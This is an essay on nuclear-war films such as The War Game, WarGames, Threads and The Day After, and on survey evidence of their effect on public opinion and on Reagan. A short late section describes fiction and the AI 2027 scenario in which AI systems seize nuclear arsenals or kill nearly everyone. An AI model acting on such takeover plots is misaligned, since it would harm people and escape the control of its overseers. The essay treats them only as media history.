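The Air Force also made its own film, *SAC Command Post*, to show that nobody could launch its bombers or missiles without authority. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, found no evidence that anyone screened it. He suggests that a film advertising the Air Force's readiness for war may have become awkward once President Johnson was seeking calmer relations with Moscow.

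The Air Force documentary *SAC Command Post* did not mention that bomber crews had some ability to use their weapons without orders, or that Eisenhower had secretly authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach the president. Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* was more accurate on this point, because its general exploits an arrangement of this kind, called Plan R.

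President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, a year and a half before *Dr. Strangelove* opened, so the two films cannot be credited with the electronic locks that later prevented unauthorized use of American warheads.

### The BBC and The War Game

Peter Watkins made *The War Game* for the BBC in 1965. It shows a nuclear attack on Kent, in southeast England, in the style of a news report, with a handheld camera and a calm narrator. Local amateurs play the victims. A firestorm suffocates people, police shoot the badly burned to end their suffering, and a firing squad executes men who took part in a food riot.

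The BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had been Britain's most senior civil servant. That September he told the government that Watkins had researched the film carefully and had not intended it as propaganda, but that broadcasting it might significantly affect public attitudes to the nuclear deterrent. Officials then watched the film. In November the BBC said that it had made its own decision not to broadcast the film, because it was "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". Historians still argue about how independent that decision was. Officials seem to have left the choice to the BBC while letting it know which outcome they preferred.

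*The War Game* went to cinemas and film societies instead, won an Academy Award for best documentary, and was shown regularly at antinuclear meetings. Most of these viewers had chosen to see it, so their reactions could not show how a general television audience would have reacted. The BBC finally broadcast it in July 1985. By then Britain had been arguing about nuclear weapons for five years, and it was too late to test Normanbrook's prediction about 1965.

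### WarGames and the computer-security directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into a military computer. The Air Force has put it in charge of launching missiles because too many officers refused to launch them in a drill. The computer cannot tell a game from a war and nearly starts a real one. The film earned over $125 million worldwide, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *war games and grim warnings*.

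Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers, says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, who used to come to his parents' dinner parties. On June 8 Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

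In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It created a steering group of senior officials to oversee the security of government computers and told the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine them for weaknesses.

Most accounts of the link, including New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), rely on the journalist Fred Kaplan. His evidence is good. The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016) quotes a New York Times article that attributes the story to participants and to documents in the Reagan Library. But a surviving draft of the policy, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), suggests a more ordinary origin. According to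 its CIA cover note, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film.

Officials might well have revised the 1977 directive anyway. But according to the cover note, including computers significantly changed the directive's scope, as one would expect if Reagan's question mattered. Officials also had another reason to include computers, because newspapers reported that summer that Milwaukee teenagers had broken into dozens of them, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The film probably got the president's attention first, and the break-ins made the subject harder to drop.

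Congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal law against hacking, which passed in 1984, and one of the Milwaukee teenagers testified. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) was one of the rules made under Reagan's directive. Congress later passed a law that took away some of the power the directive had given the NSA, because members did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers.

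These were real changes, but they had little to do with the film's main warning against letting computers decide whether to launch missiles. The directive dealt only with protecting information and the systems that carried it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the writers, had been warning the Defense Department about break-ins for years. Through *WarGames*, his warning reached a president who could act on it without Soviet agreement or a change in nuclear strategy. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that the president's views on nuclear weapons were already settled and that no film changed them.

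### Testament and Threads

Lynne Littman's *Testament* (1983) follows a mother in a small California town that no bomb hits. There is a flash, the television goes dead, and over the next weeks radiation kills many of her neighbors and two of her three children. Overpeck notes that Littman made the film for public television before it went to theaters. It took in about $2 million in theaters, which implies roughly 650,000 viewers at the ticket prices of the time. That was less than 1% of the audience for ABC's *The Day After* the same season.

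The BBC's *Threads*, written by Barry Hines and directed by Mick Jackson, drew 6.9 million viewers on September 23, 1984, about one in eight people in Britain. It begins with a young couple in Sheffield who are expecting a baby and decorating a flat while the news reports a crisis in Iran. The government broadcasts its *Protect and Survive* advice, and the bombs fall before the families have finished following it. The city's emergency officials suffocate in their basement. The story continues for thirteen years, through a nuclear winter and failed harvests, and the survivors' children grow up barely able to speak.

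Many people who saw *Threads* still describe it as the most frightening thing they have ever watched. But nobody seems to have published a survey of its viewers taken before and after the broadcast in September 1984. The growth of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament isn't good evidence of the film's effect either, because most of it happened before then.

### Choices about how to tell the story

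| Production | Main characters | How the danger begins | Ending | Remedy shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Beach* | Civilians and a submarine crew | Unclear, perhaps by mistake | Extinction | None |
| *Dr. Strangelove* | Leaders and a bomber crew | An insane general | Doomsday machine explodes | None |
| *Fail Safe* | Leaders | Equipment fault | Moscow and New York destroyed | Better control of machines, by implication |
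| *The War Game* | Ordinary people and local officials | Crises over Vietnam and Berlin | Traumatized survivors | None |
| *WarGames* | A teenager and generals | A computer playing a game | War averted | Keep people in control |
| *Testament* | A family | Never explained | A dying town | None |
| *Threads* | Two families and local officials | Conflict in Iran | Social collapse | None |

Films about leaders show how a decision could go wrong, which gives viewers a specific problem to want fixed. The family in *Testament* doesn't know who dropped the bombs, so the film conveys the loss without showing how to prevent it. The attack in *Fail Safe* is an accident, so a viewer can ask for safer controls without forming an opinion about the Soviet Union. If the Soviets had attacked deliberately, the same viewer might have asked for more missiles.

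Depicting human extinction makes preventing war seem more urgent, but it also makes preparation seem pointless, as Hoegh complained about *On the Beach*. *Threads* shows survivors, but their condition is so bad that viewers have little reason to stock a shelter. Officials can dispute particular details in a documentary-style film, because it invites viewers to treat what they see as fact, but they have more difficulty rebutting satire with facts.

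All this concerns what the films made available to their viewers. What viewers did with it is another matter.

### Inferring effects from content

Overpeck finds that most scholarship on nuclear films examines the films' messages and takes the audience's response for granted. He cites Garth Jowett, who admitted it was unclear whether the films of the early 1950s had worked as propaganda and then asserted that "they must have had an effect on the audience."

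Underwood's *The Apocalypse will be Televised* (2011) similarly argues that American networks "likely confused" viewers in the 1980s by mixing fact and fiction. One of her cases, NBC's *Special Bulletin* of March 1983, imitated live news coverage of antinuclear terrorists whose homemade bomb destroys Charleston, South Carolina. Viewers' calls provide a rough check on her claim. NBC's own stations in five cities received about 2,200 calls that night, and 43 of the 731 calls to the New York station were from people asking whether the program was real. The program confused some people despite repeated on-screen notices, but the calls don't suggest that it confused most viewers. Some confused viewers may have changed the channel instead of calling.

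Viewers can also agree about a film's message but draw opposite conclusions from it. Overpeck cites the scholar Celeste Condit, who argued that people judge a message by values they already hold. Someone who learned from *Threads* that nobody could win a nuclear war might want Britain to give up its weapons, or to acquire more of them to deter an attack.

Researchers surveyed viewers of *The Day After*, but for the productions in the table, the evidence is audience sizes, reviews, officials' fears and the events that followed Reagan's question. Claims that any of these productions turned the public against nuclear weapons, or made people despair, are assumptions.

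### From A House of Dynamite to AI 2027

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, which Netflix released in October 2025, follows officials who have less than twenty minutes to respond to a missile heading for Chicago and don't know who fired it. Bigelow shows the same minutes three times and ends before the president announces his decision. Netflix counted 22.1 million views in the first three days, which is the hours watched divided by the film's length, not the number of people who watched.

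In the film, American interceptors miss, and an official puts their chance of success at 61%. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency responded in an internal memo, which Bloomberg obtained, that real interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade. But there had been only a handful of tests in that time, and the success rate over the program's whole history was below 60%. As in 1959, officials disputed a technical detail, but this time the film's figure was more defensible than theirs.

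Films about AI catastrophe draw many viewers, but there is almost no research on their audiences. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), in which an AI takes over the world's nuclear arsenals, earned nearly $600 million. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in American theaters in 2026, is a comedy about a man from the future who recruits the customers of a diner to stop a rogue AI. The documentary *The AI Doc*, also from 2026, features interviews with people who fear the technology and people who are building it. No published survey appears to have compared viewers' opinions before and after any of the three.

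The nearest evidence is from 2018, when the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have persuaded them, or people who already disliked these weapons may have been more likely to watch.

*AI 2027* is a written scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025. It describes, month by month, an American company that uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow, but a small group ends up with enormous power. Unlike *Threads*, the scenario shows a decision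 that changes the outcome, made by company executives and government officials.

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but no policy is known to have resulted. The scenario's dates make it vivid, but they also make it easy to dismiss if they pass uneventfully. Kokotajlo said when it came out that he thought 2028 was somewhat more likely.

President Biden is a closer parallel to Reagan. In 2023 he watched the previous *Mission: Impossible* film, which features the same rogue AI, at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed later told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, but the White House had already summoned the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film opened.

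## The Day After and the research on its effects

ABC's television film *The Day After*, broadcast on November 20, 1983, follows people in and around Kansas City through a nuclear war. It was the most-watched television film yet. Several teams of researchers surveyed the public before and after the broadcast, which hardly anyone had done for earlier nuclear films. They found that people became gloomier about nuclear war and thought about it more, but barely changed their minds about what the government should do. President Reagan, who saw the film almost six weeks early, reacted in much the same way.

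### A war in Kansas

Brandon Stoddard, the head of ABC's film division, got the idea for *The Day After* from *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. He wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary Americans rather than to presidents in bunkers. Edward Hume wrote the script, and Nicholas Meyer, who had just made a *Star Trek* film, directed it.

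The filmmakers set The Day After in Kansas City and in Lawrence, a nearby college town. The area was a plausible target because the Air Force kept 150 missiles in silos across western Missouri. But Overpeck points out that New York would have been just as plausible, and that Americans had long thought of the Midwest as the home of conservative, hard-working people. The film's farmers and surgeons were harder for a Reagan voter to dismiss than New Yorkers would have been. The characters were also nearly all white and Christian, so the people the film presented as ordinary Americans were a fairly narrow group.

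For the first hour of *The Day After*, a farm family prepares for a wedding while the radio reports a worsening crisis over Berlin. Then missiles rise from the silos behind the farms, and everyone who sees them knows that Soviet missiles will arrive within half an hour. The survivors face radiation sickness, looting and firing squads. Officials advise farmers to scrape the contaminated topsoil off their fields. One farmer scoffs at the idea, and squatters later kill him. At the end, viewers read on screen that a real war would be worse.

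Stoddard called the film apolitical, and ABC had commercial reasons to want it to look that way. The producers removed a reference to the Pershing missiles that NATO was about to station in West Germany. They also gave up the Defense Department's help, because the department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. The audience has to piece together the sequence of events from snatches of news, and two early viewers reached different conclusions. The Los Angeles Times critic Howard Rosenberg wrote that viewers never learn who pushed the button first. A White House aide thought the film showed the United States exploding the first nuclear weapon.

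Hume's reading list was less neutral than Stoddard's description. It included Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a book by Helen Caldicott, a film that Physicians for Social Responsibility had been showing at freeze meetings, and two government reports, but nothing that supported the administration's claims about surviving a war. Shortly before the broadcast, Meyer stopped pretending to be neutral and told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar."

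ABC had planned to show four hours over two nights but cut the film to about two hours on one night. Its censors removed a scene in which a child wakes screaming from a nightmare about nuclear war, a cut Meyer thought ludicrous given what they left in. Advertisers were nervous. ABC had asked $135,000 for a thirty-second commercial and eventually sold all the slots, but reportedly for less, and it kept the buyers' names secret for fear of boycotts. It ran the commercials before the attack so that none would appear between scenes of radiation sickness.

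Sources disagree about whether the White House tried to stop the film. Stoddard's daughter, in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), writes that her father was repeatedly warned not to make it, "even by the White House." Overpeck found no credible evidence for rumors at the time that the administration had pressed ABC to cancel it, and attributes the delay from May to November to unfinished special effects. The daughter could be right about the warnings even if the rumors were false, since a private warning might leave no written record. By the autumn, officials were planning how to use the film.

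### Two campaigns for one film

Antinuclear activists had pirated copies of *The Day After* well before ABC broadcast it. Overpeck quotes Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War boasting that the network was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

The freeze campaign, SANE and other groups sent their local branches kits for organizing viewing parties. The kits included discussion questions, press releases and a speaker's manual that told people to prepare good quotes for radio and television. Organizers wanted the parties to look like gatherings of neighbors rather than political meetings, and one suggested using the American flag. In Lawrence, more than 500 people held a candlelight vigil on the night of the broadcast. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programs within about a day of the broadcast.

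Activists tried to give frightened viewers something to do. One group had obtained the number 800-NUCLEAR and wanted to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for the next 48 hours. People who watched at an organized party could pick up a leaflet afterward, but most viewers saw the film at home, and neither the story nor the commercials named a group they could call.

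Kevin Hopkins, who directed the Office of Policy Information, helped plan the White House's response to the film. After seeing it, he wrote a memo titled *The Day After* to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, calling the film "well-done and powerful" and saying it could significantly affect public opinion (Hopkins, 1983). He recommended that Reagan speak on television for five minutes immediately before the broadcast, warning that a speech earlier in the week might enlarge the film's audience.

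Hopkins also drafted an article advising conservatives not to mock the film's dialogue, complain about its politics, criticize ABC for showing it, deny that nuclear war was possible, or argue about how bad such a war would be. Any of these would look petty to someone who had just watched people turn into skeletons. Hopkins advised them instead to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war and then argue about how to prevent one.

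His draft speech for Reagan followed this plan. Reagan would have told viewers that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, because both countries would keep thousands of warheads. He would then have presented arms reductions, deterrence and missile defense as better answers. The point about the freeze was fair, since stopping production removes no existing weapons. Hopkins's article was less fair, because it imagined a unilateral American freeze leading the Soviet Union to start a war, although the freeze campaign wanted both countries to stop producing weapons.

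Reagan didn't give the speech, but the administration adopted much the same approach. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016) finds that officials made an unprecedented effort not to attack the film in public and worked with private conservative groups to promote the president's policies. But they did not control every conservative. Jerry Falwell's Moral Majority threatened the advertisers with a boycott, and William Rusher, publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

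Hänni judges the campaign a success. The polls are consistent with that judgment, because support for Reagan did not fall after the broadcast, but they can't show whether it would have fallen if his officials had said nothing.

### Eighty million or a hundred million

The film was watched by 46% of American households with a television (a rating of 46). It was on in 62% of the households using a television at the time (a share of 62).

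Most accounts put the film's audience at about 100 million people, while one academic study gives "over 80 million". The film's rating of 46 meant that about 38.5 million households watched, so the higher figure implies 2.6 viewers per household and the lower one 2.1. The average American household then had about 2.7 members, including babies, so the higher figure would require nearly everyone in those homes to have watched. Yet the National Education Association had issued its first ever parent advisory to keep children from watching alone, and some educators wanted younger children kept away altogether. Viewing parties would have raised the average, and the higher figure may include people who watched only part of the film. A cautious estimate might fall between the two, which is still more than a third of the country.

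As soon as the film ended, ABC broadcast a live edition of its discussion program *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, began by assuring viewers that Lawrence, Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were still there. He then interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who got to interpret the film for its audience before any of its critics or supporters. Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades.

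The panel that followed consisted of Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, William F. Buckley, Carl Sagan and Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and asked whether the country should make policy by "scaring ourselves to death". Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, each worrying about who had more matches. None of the six came from the freeze campaign, which had done much to promote the film. Audience members asked questions in the last half hour, some from notes they had taken during the broadcast.

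The panic that officials, psychiatrists and reporters had expected did not come. Physicians had cleared their schedules for distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet. Some people found the film hard to bear, and one viewer in Houston told the New York Times of being "about to pass out". But many news reports began with distraught viewers even when reporters had found just as many calm ones. Parents surveyed by telephone the next night said the film had upset older children more than younger ones but had not been very upsetting overall. The age difference makes sense if small children react mainly to frightening images, while teenagers understand what the events shown would mean.

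### What a before-and-after survey can show

A panel study interviews the same people more than once, for example before and after a film. If they are more worried the second time, the cause may be the film or something else that happened between the interviews. Two days after The Day After was broadcast in November 1983, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of American missiles, and the next day the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in Geneva.

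The usual solution is to compare viewers with people who didn't watch. Suppose viewers' worry rises ten points, from 50 to 60 on some scale, while nonviewers' rises eight, from 45 to 53. Crediting the film with the two-point difference would be too simple, for two reasons.

Viewers had chosen to watch, and people already becoming more anxious about nuclear war might have been more likely to turn on ABC. If so, part of the two-point difference would have appeared without the film. The first interview could also have contributed to the difference, since people who have just answered half an hour of questions about nuclear war may pay more attention to a film about it.

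Even nonviewers had seen magazine covers about the film, heard about it at work or church, and perhaps discussed it with their children's teachers. If this exposure caused some of their eight-point rise, then subtracting that rise removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The panel provides fairly good evidence that opinion changed during those weeks, but it is much less useful for separating the effects of the film, the controversy about it, and the news.

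An experiment could deal with the first problem by randomly choosing who watches the film. But volunteers in a laboratory would not have had the weeks of anticipation, the debate afterward or the knowledge that half the country was watching with them, and these experiences may have mattered as much as the film.

### The same-evening surveys

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, instead telephoned two random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, one before the film and one after it. The surveys were only a few hours apart, so neither the Soviet walkout nor the vote in West Germany could affect the comparison.

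The film did not change people's views of nuclear war or of military spending on weapons. Support for Reagan rose, which the researchers had not expected. They described this as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency of people to support their president in a crisis. A George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites, apparently from the same research, found no change in support for a nuclear freeze.

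The rally is hard to credit to the film alone. Shultz appeared immediately after it, so people surveyed by telephone later that evening might have been responding to him. Or fear may have made them want to trust whoever was in charge. Either explanation would disappoint Meyer, who had wanted to expose the administration, but only the first would mean that the White House's plan had worked.

Surveying people before and after the broadcast on the same evening can also miss effects that came earlier or later. Americans had already seen weeks of publicity by Sunday evening, so anyone influenced by the controversy would have given their changed answer in the "before" survey. A survey that ended that night also couldn't detect an opinion that someone formed on Tuesday after arguing with a colleague.

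### More worry, more gloom, the same policies

For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and questioned the same people again afterward. They thought the opinion polls had concentrated too much on government policy, so they asked different questions.

Viewers' attitudes changed substantially after they watched *The Day After*. Nuclear war became more salient to them. They rated their chances of surviving one lower than before, and were less eager to survive. They reacted to the idea of nuclear war with more passive emotions, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Granberg and Faye had found a similar drop in the wish to survive among people who watched Erik Barnouw's Hiroshima documentary, so this result doesn't depend on one film or one group of viewers.

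Many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, not just among viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to the film's impact. That is probably right, since nonviewers could hardly have avoided the publicity, but the news from Europe could have produced some of the same gloom. After the broadcast, people were also more likely to say that they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. This change is easier to attribute to the film because it was especially pronounced among viewers.

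Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' intention to stop nuclear war rose after the film, even though their confidence fell. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, reasonably expected that intention to weaken, because the film would frighten viewers without showing them a clear way to remove the threat. The loss of confidence fits this theory, but the rise in intentions does not. People may say they intend to do something because they feel they ought to, even if they doubt it will help.

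The two sets of findings are broadly compatible, since Crossen and colleagues asked mainly about weapons and policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings, expectations and plans. A viewer could sleep badly for a week after the film and still think the best way to prevent nuclear war was whichever policy he or she had favored before, whether a bigger arsenal or a freeze.

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published another study of the film in 1985. In Overpeck's summary, they found little sign that the film had turned people against Reagan's policies, but found that it had made many viewers consider nuclear war a more important social and political concern. Time reported a poll in which viewers were more supportive of Reagan's nuclear policies after the film and thought nuclear war less likely. They may have reasoned that no leader who had seen such a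 film would start a war.

Support for a mutual freeze also had limited room to grow. Fiske puts it at 77% in the years around the film, and the people who still opposed a freeze after three years of campaigning were presumably the hardest to persuade. Before the missiles arrive, the film's characters also never discuss in any depth the questions that divided supporters of a freeze from supporters of deterrence. Both sides already agreed that nuclear war would be horrible, but they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would honor an agreement and whether more weapons made an attack less likely.

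A television news program followed two families as they watched *The Day After*. The Levys, who supported deterrence, saw the film as propaganda meant to condition Americans to disarm, while the Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, saw it as a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families thought the film's message was against nuclear weapons, and neither could name a scene that had affected their opinion. They judged the film by values they already held, as Condit had argued viewers do, although two families are too few to show how a hundred million viewers responded.

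The increase in salience is harder to trace beyond the weeks around the broadcast. The Time polls that Powell used show almost no rise in worry between late September and December, so any effect of the film on worry may have passed by then. Expectations of nuclear war had peaked the year before, so the subject was already prominent when the film gave people an occasion to talk about it. This makes it difficult to accept the suggestion in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that the film and the citizens of Lawrence show how nuclear war "took center stage in 1983".

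### Did anyone call the White House?

If intentions to act rose, some viewers should have acted. The morning after the broadcast, the Los Angeles Times reported that the White House had received so many calls that its operators would need a day to count them. But in an earlier article, published in 1985, Schofield and Pavelchak described the number of calls as ordinary.

The second account is more believable. The film ended late on a Sunday evening, so the newspaper went to press before anyone had a total, and a statement that counting would take a day doesn't show how many people called. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, most of them favorable. NBC's own stations had received more than twice as many in March about *Special Bulletin*, which had a much smaller audience. The networks may have counted differently, but these figures don't suggest that viewers called in unusually large numbers.

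Crossen and colleagues also checked for changes in behavior by asking about contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. They concluded that the film had not mobilized a new movement against nuclear weapons. The exact number of calls to the White House may be recoverable, because the Reagan Library's archival guide *Popular Media, 1980s* lists the telephone tally sheets for the film.

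The film more plausibly led people to take smaller actions. Physicians for Social Responsibility claimed, without citing research, that more people wanted to learn about nuclear war and how to help prevent it. Surveys from the period do suggest that people looked for more information. Six months later, a high school senior told the New York Times that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another student said that he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got tired of the subject.

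Overpeck credits the film with motivating "popular action, if not political change." His own evidence suggests a smaller role for the film, since groups that had been campaigning for years organized most of the vigils, parties and town meetings he describes. These events probably did reach people who would not otherwise have come. But when an organization spends months preparing a meeting to follow a film, the meeting is evidence of the organization's work at least as much as of the film's power.

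### Reagan at Camp David

The largest claim made for the film is based on Reagan's reaction to it. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents the film as having helped shift American strategy in the Cold War. In this account, Reagan had spoken loosely about nuclear war until the film showed him what it would look like, and four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles.

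Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of October 10, 1983. In his diary entry that day, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983). He noted that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 commercials and that he could see why. He concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, a passage usually left out by people who credit the film with changing him.

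The film upset Reagan but did not change his view that deterrence was the way to prevent such a war. In his diary entry for November 18, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" as an argument for continuing existing policy. Two days after the broadcast, he told reporters that the film was well handled but "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

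In his diary entry for November 20, the day of the broadcast, Reagan did not mention *The Day After*. He wrote that he missed his wife, that Israel had bombed targets in Lebanon, and that he had watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood* that afternoon. He had already seen ABC's film, so the omission is only weak evidence, but one would not expect it if the film was transforming his views.

Reagan's 1990 memoir is the main source for a stronger effect. Overpeck reports that Reagan quoted his October reaction there. In Overpeck's reading, the film convinced Reagan that a nuclear war could not be won, and when he learned that some officers thought otherwise, he sped up work on missile defense. This sequence is doubtful because Reagan held both opinions before he saw the film. He had said on the radio in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won", and he had announced his missile defense program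 in March 1983. The film could have strengthened these opinions, but Reagan's memoir came out after a successful treaty, when he was likely to trace the treaty's origins to memorable events.

Reagan's diary also shows other influences pushing him in the same direction. On November 18, the day he wrote about taking over the film, he and Shultz discussed setting up better channels to Moscow. He had come to think that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should tell them nobody intended to attack. The same day, the defense secretary and General Vessey briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called a "most sobering experience". He had asked for that work in October 1981, two years before *The Day After*, so the film did not start his interest in what a nuclear war would involve.

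Reagan's actions that month did not change. His administration went ahead with the missiles in West Germany, and the Soviet negotiators left Geneva in protest on November 23, according to the Reagan Foundation's note beside his *Diary Entry* for that day. Reagan believed the missiles would eventually bring them back. If the film had turned him against nuclear weapons, he might have been expected at least to delay the deployment, which he could have done at any point in the six weeks after he watched it.

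*The Day After* may have made Reagan slightly more receptive to arms reductions later on. He was a former actor who took films seriously, and computer-security officials had already had to answer a question he asked about *WarGames*. The film's vivid picture of Kansas may have stayed with him through the negotiations. His diary shows that he felt depressed the morning he watched it and wanted to prevent nuclear war, but nothing in it connects the film to a decision.

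Meyer said in 2010 that Reagan never sent him a telegram crediting his film with a part in the arms agreement Reagan signed with Gorbachev. The story that he did has circulated for years, and Meyer thought it had grown out of a letter from a friend.

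## Why worry about nuclear war rarely became political action

Viewers of *The Day After* told researchers that they intended to do something about nuclear war, but few seem to have done so. Americans had responded to the bomb in much the same way since 1946. They knew it was terrible, and more and more of them expected to die if a war came, but only a small minority ever wrote a letter or joined a group. The surveys suggest that most people didn't act because they seldom thought about nuclear war and saw little they could do about it. Some psychologists in the 1980s thought instead that people must be suppressing their fear.

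### Leaving it to the government

In June and August 1946, before and after two American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, interviewers questioned Americans at length about the bomb. Sylvia Eberhart (1947) reported the results for a committee led by the sociologist Leonard Cottrell. Ninety-eight percent had heard of the bomb. Half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

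Only about one in seven of those who didn't worry said that the bomb posed no threat, for example because other countries didn't have it. Most gave reasons that could apply to any distant problem: they were busy, worrying wouldn't help, or it was somebody else's job. One person knew that the bomb could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." An apple picker who earned a dollar a bushel said, "Let it come. I don't think about it."

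The interviews also show that only part of the atomic scientists' message had reached the public. Most people who gave an estimate expected other countries to build the bomb fairly soon, so they had accepted that the secret wouldn't last. But well over a third thought the United States would find a defense first, and a third couldn't say what the United Nations was for, although the scientists wanted an international authority to control atomic energy. Many people opposed giving the UN "the secret" minutes after saying that other countries would soon work it out. Eberhart concluded that people can accept a fact without letting it affect the rest of their thinking, and she doubted that repeating it would alarm them much more.

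### One chance in three

Stephen Withey of the University of Michigan surveyed Americans about civil defense in the early 1950s. On average they put the chance of another world war at about even, and they overwhelmingly expected it to be nuclear. But 68% thought the armed forces would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. They talked about food shortages, morale and broken railways, as if they expected to survive.

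The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983. Bernard Kramer, Michael Kalick and Michael Milburn reviewed polls from 1945 to 1982 and found that people no longer believed the military could prevent heavy damage, but that most worried relatively little.

Fiske put these findings together in 1986. In a Pittsburgh survey she had helped to run, respondents on average put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. If they also expected such a war to kill them, they were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. She compared the average American to a friend with cancer who has the same odds of dying, believes she can't change them, rarely thinks about them and goes on with her normal life. Why weren't people upset about the bomb when most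 would be very upset by such a diagnosis?

The arithmetic in Fiske's example is right, but the comparison with cancer makes people look more careless than they were. A one-in-three chance of nuclear war, spread evenly over forty years, is about 1% a year, whereas a cancer patient usually finds out much sooner whether she will survive. People's estimates of the risk were also uncertain. The average in a Chicago survey was one in two, but Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin later showed that people who answer "50%" sometimes just mean that they don't know. When Gallup asked a national sample about the next ten years, roughly half called nuclear war fairly or very unlikely. People still seem to have believed the risk was much greater than their behavior implied, but the gap is narrower than Fiske's example suggests.

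Worry about nuclear war did rise at times. The share of male high school seniors who often worried about it rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, according to *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986). Girls' answers changed similarly. Yet most seniors in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

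Adults gave different answers depending on whether pollsters asked how much or how often they worried. In the Time polls that Powell used, between 51% and 60% of Americans in 1983 said that nuclear war worried them "a lot". But when Newsweek asked in 1981 how often people worried, only 18% said frequently. Another 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. Both kinds of answer can be honest, since a person can worry a lot about nuclear war but rarely think about it.

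### What the pollster puts on the list

In October 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima, Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem the country would face in the coming year. Forty-two percent said jobs, 32% said strikes and labor troubles, and 2% said controlling the atomic bomb.

This was an open question, which people answer in their own words, whereas a closed question gives them a list to choose from. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick compared the two in 1986 and found that many more people chose nuclear war from a list than brought it up themselves. The open question measures what is already on people's minds, while the closed one measures how they rank a danger once they are reminded of it. A campaigner who relies only on the closed result will overestimate how many people already have nuclear war on their minds.

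Survey answers also depend on the question's time frame. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that people rarely named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem. But these were the most common answers when people were asked to name the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it. Nuclear war is also a future danger to the whole world, so the standard question about the country's most important problem probably understates how serious people thought it was.

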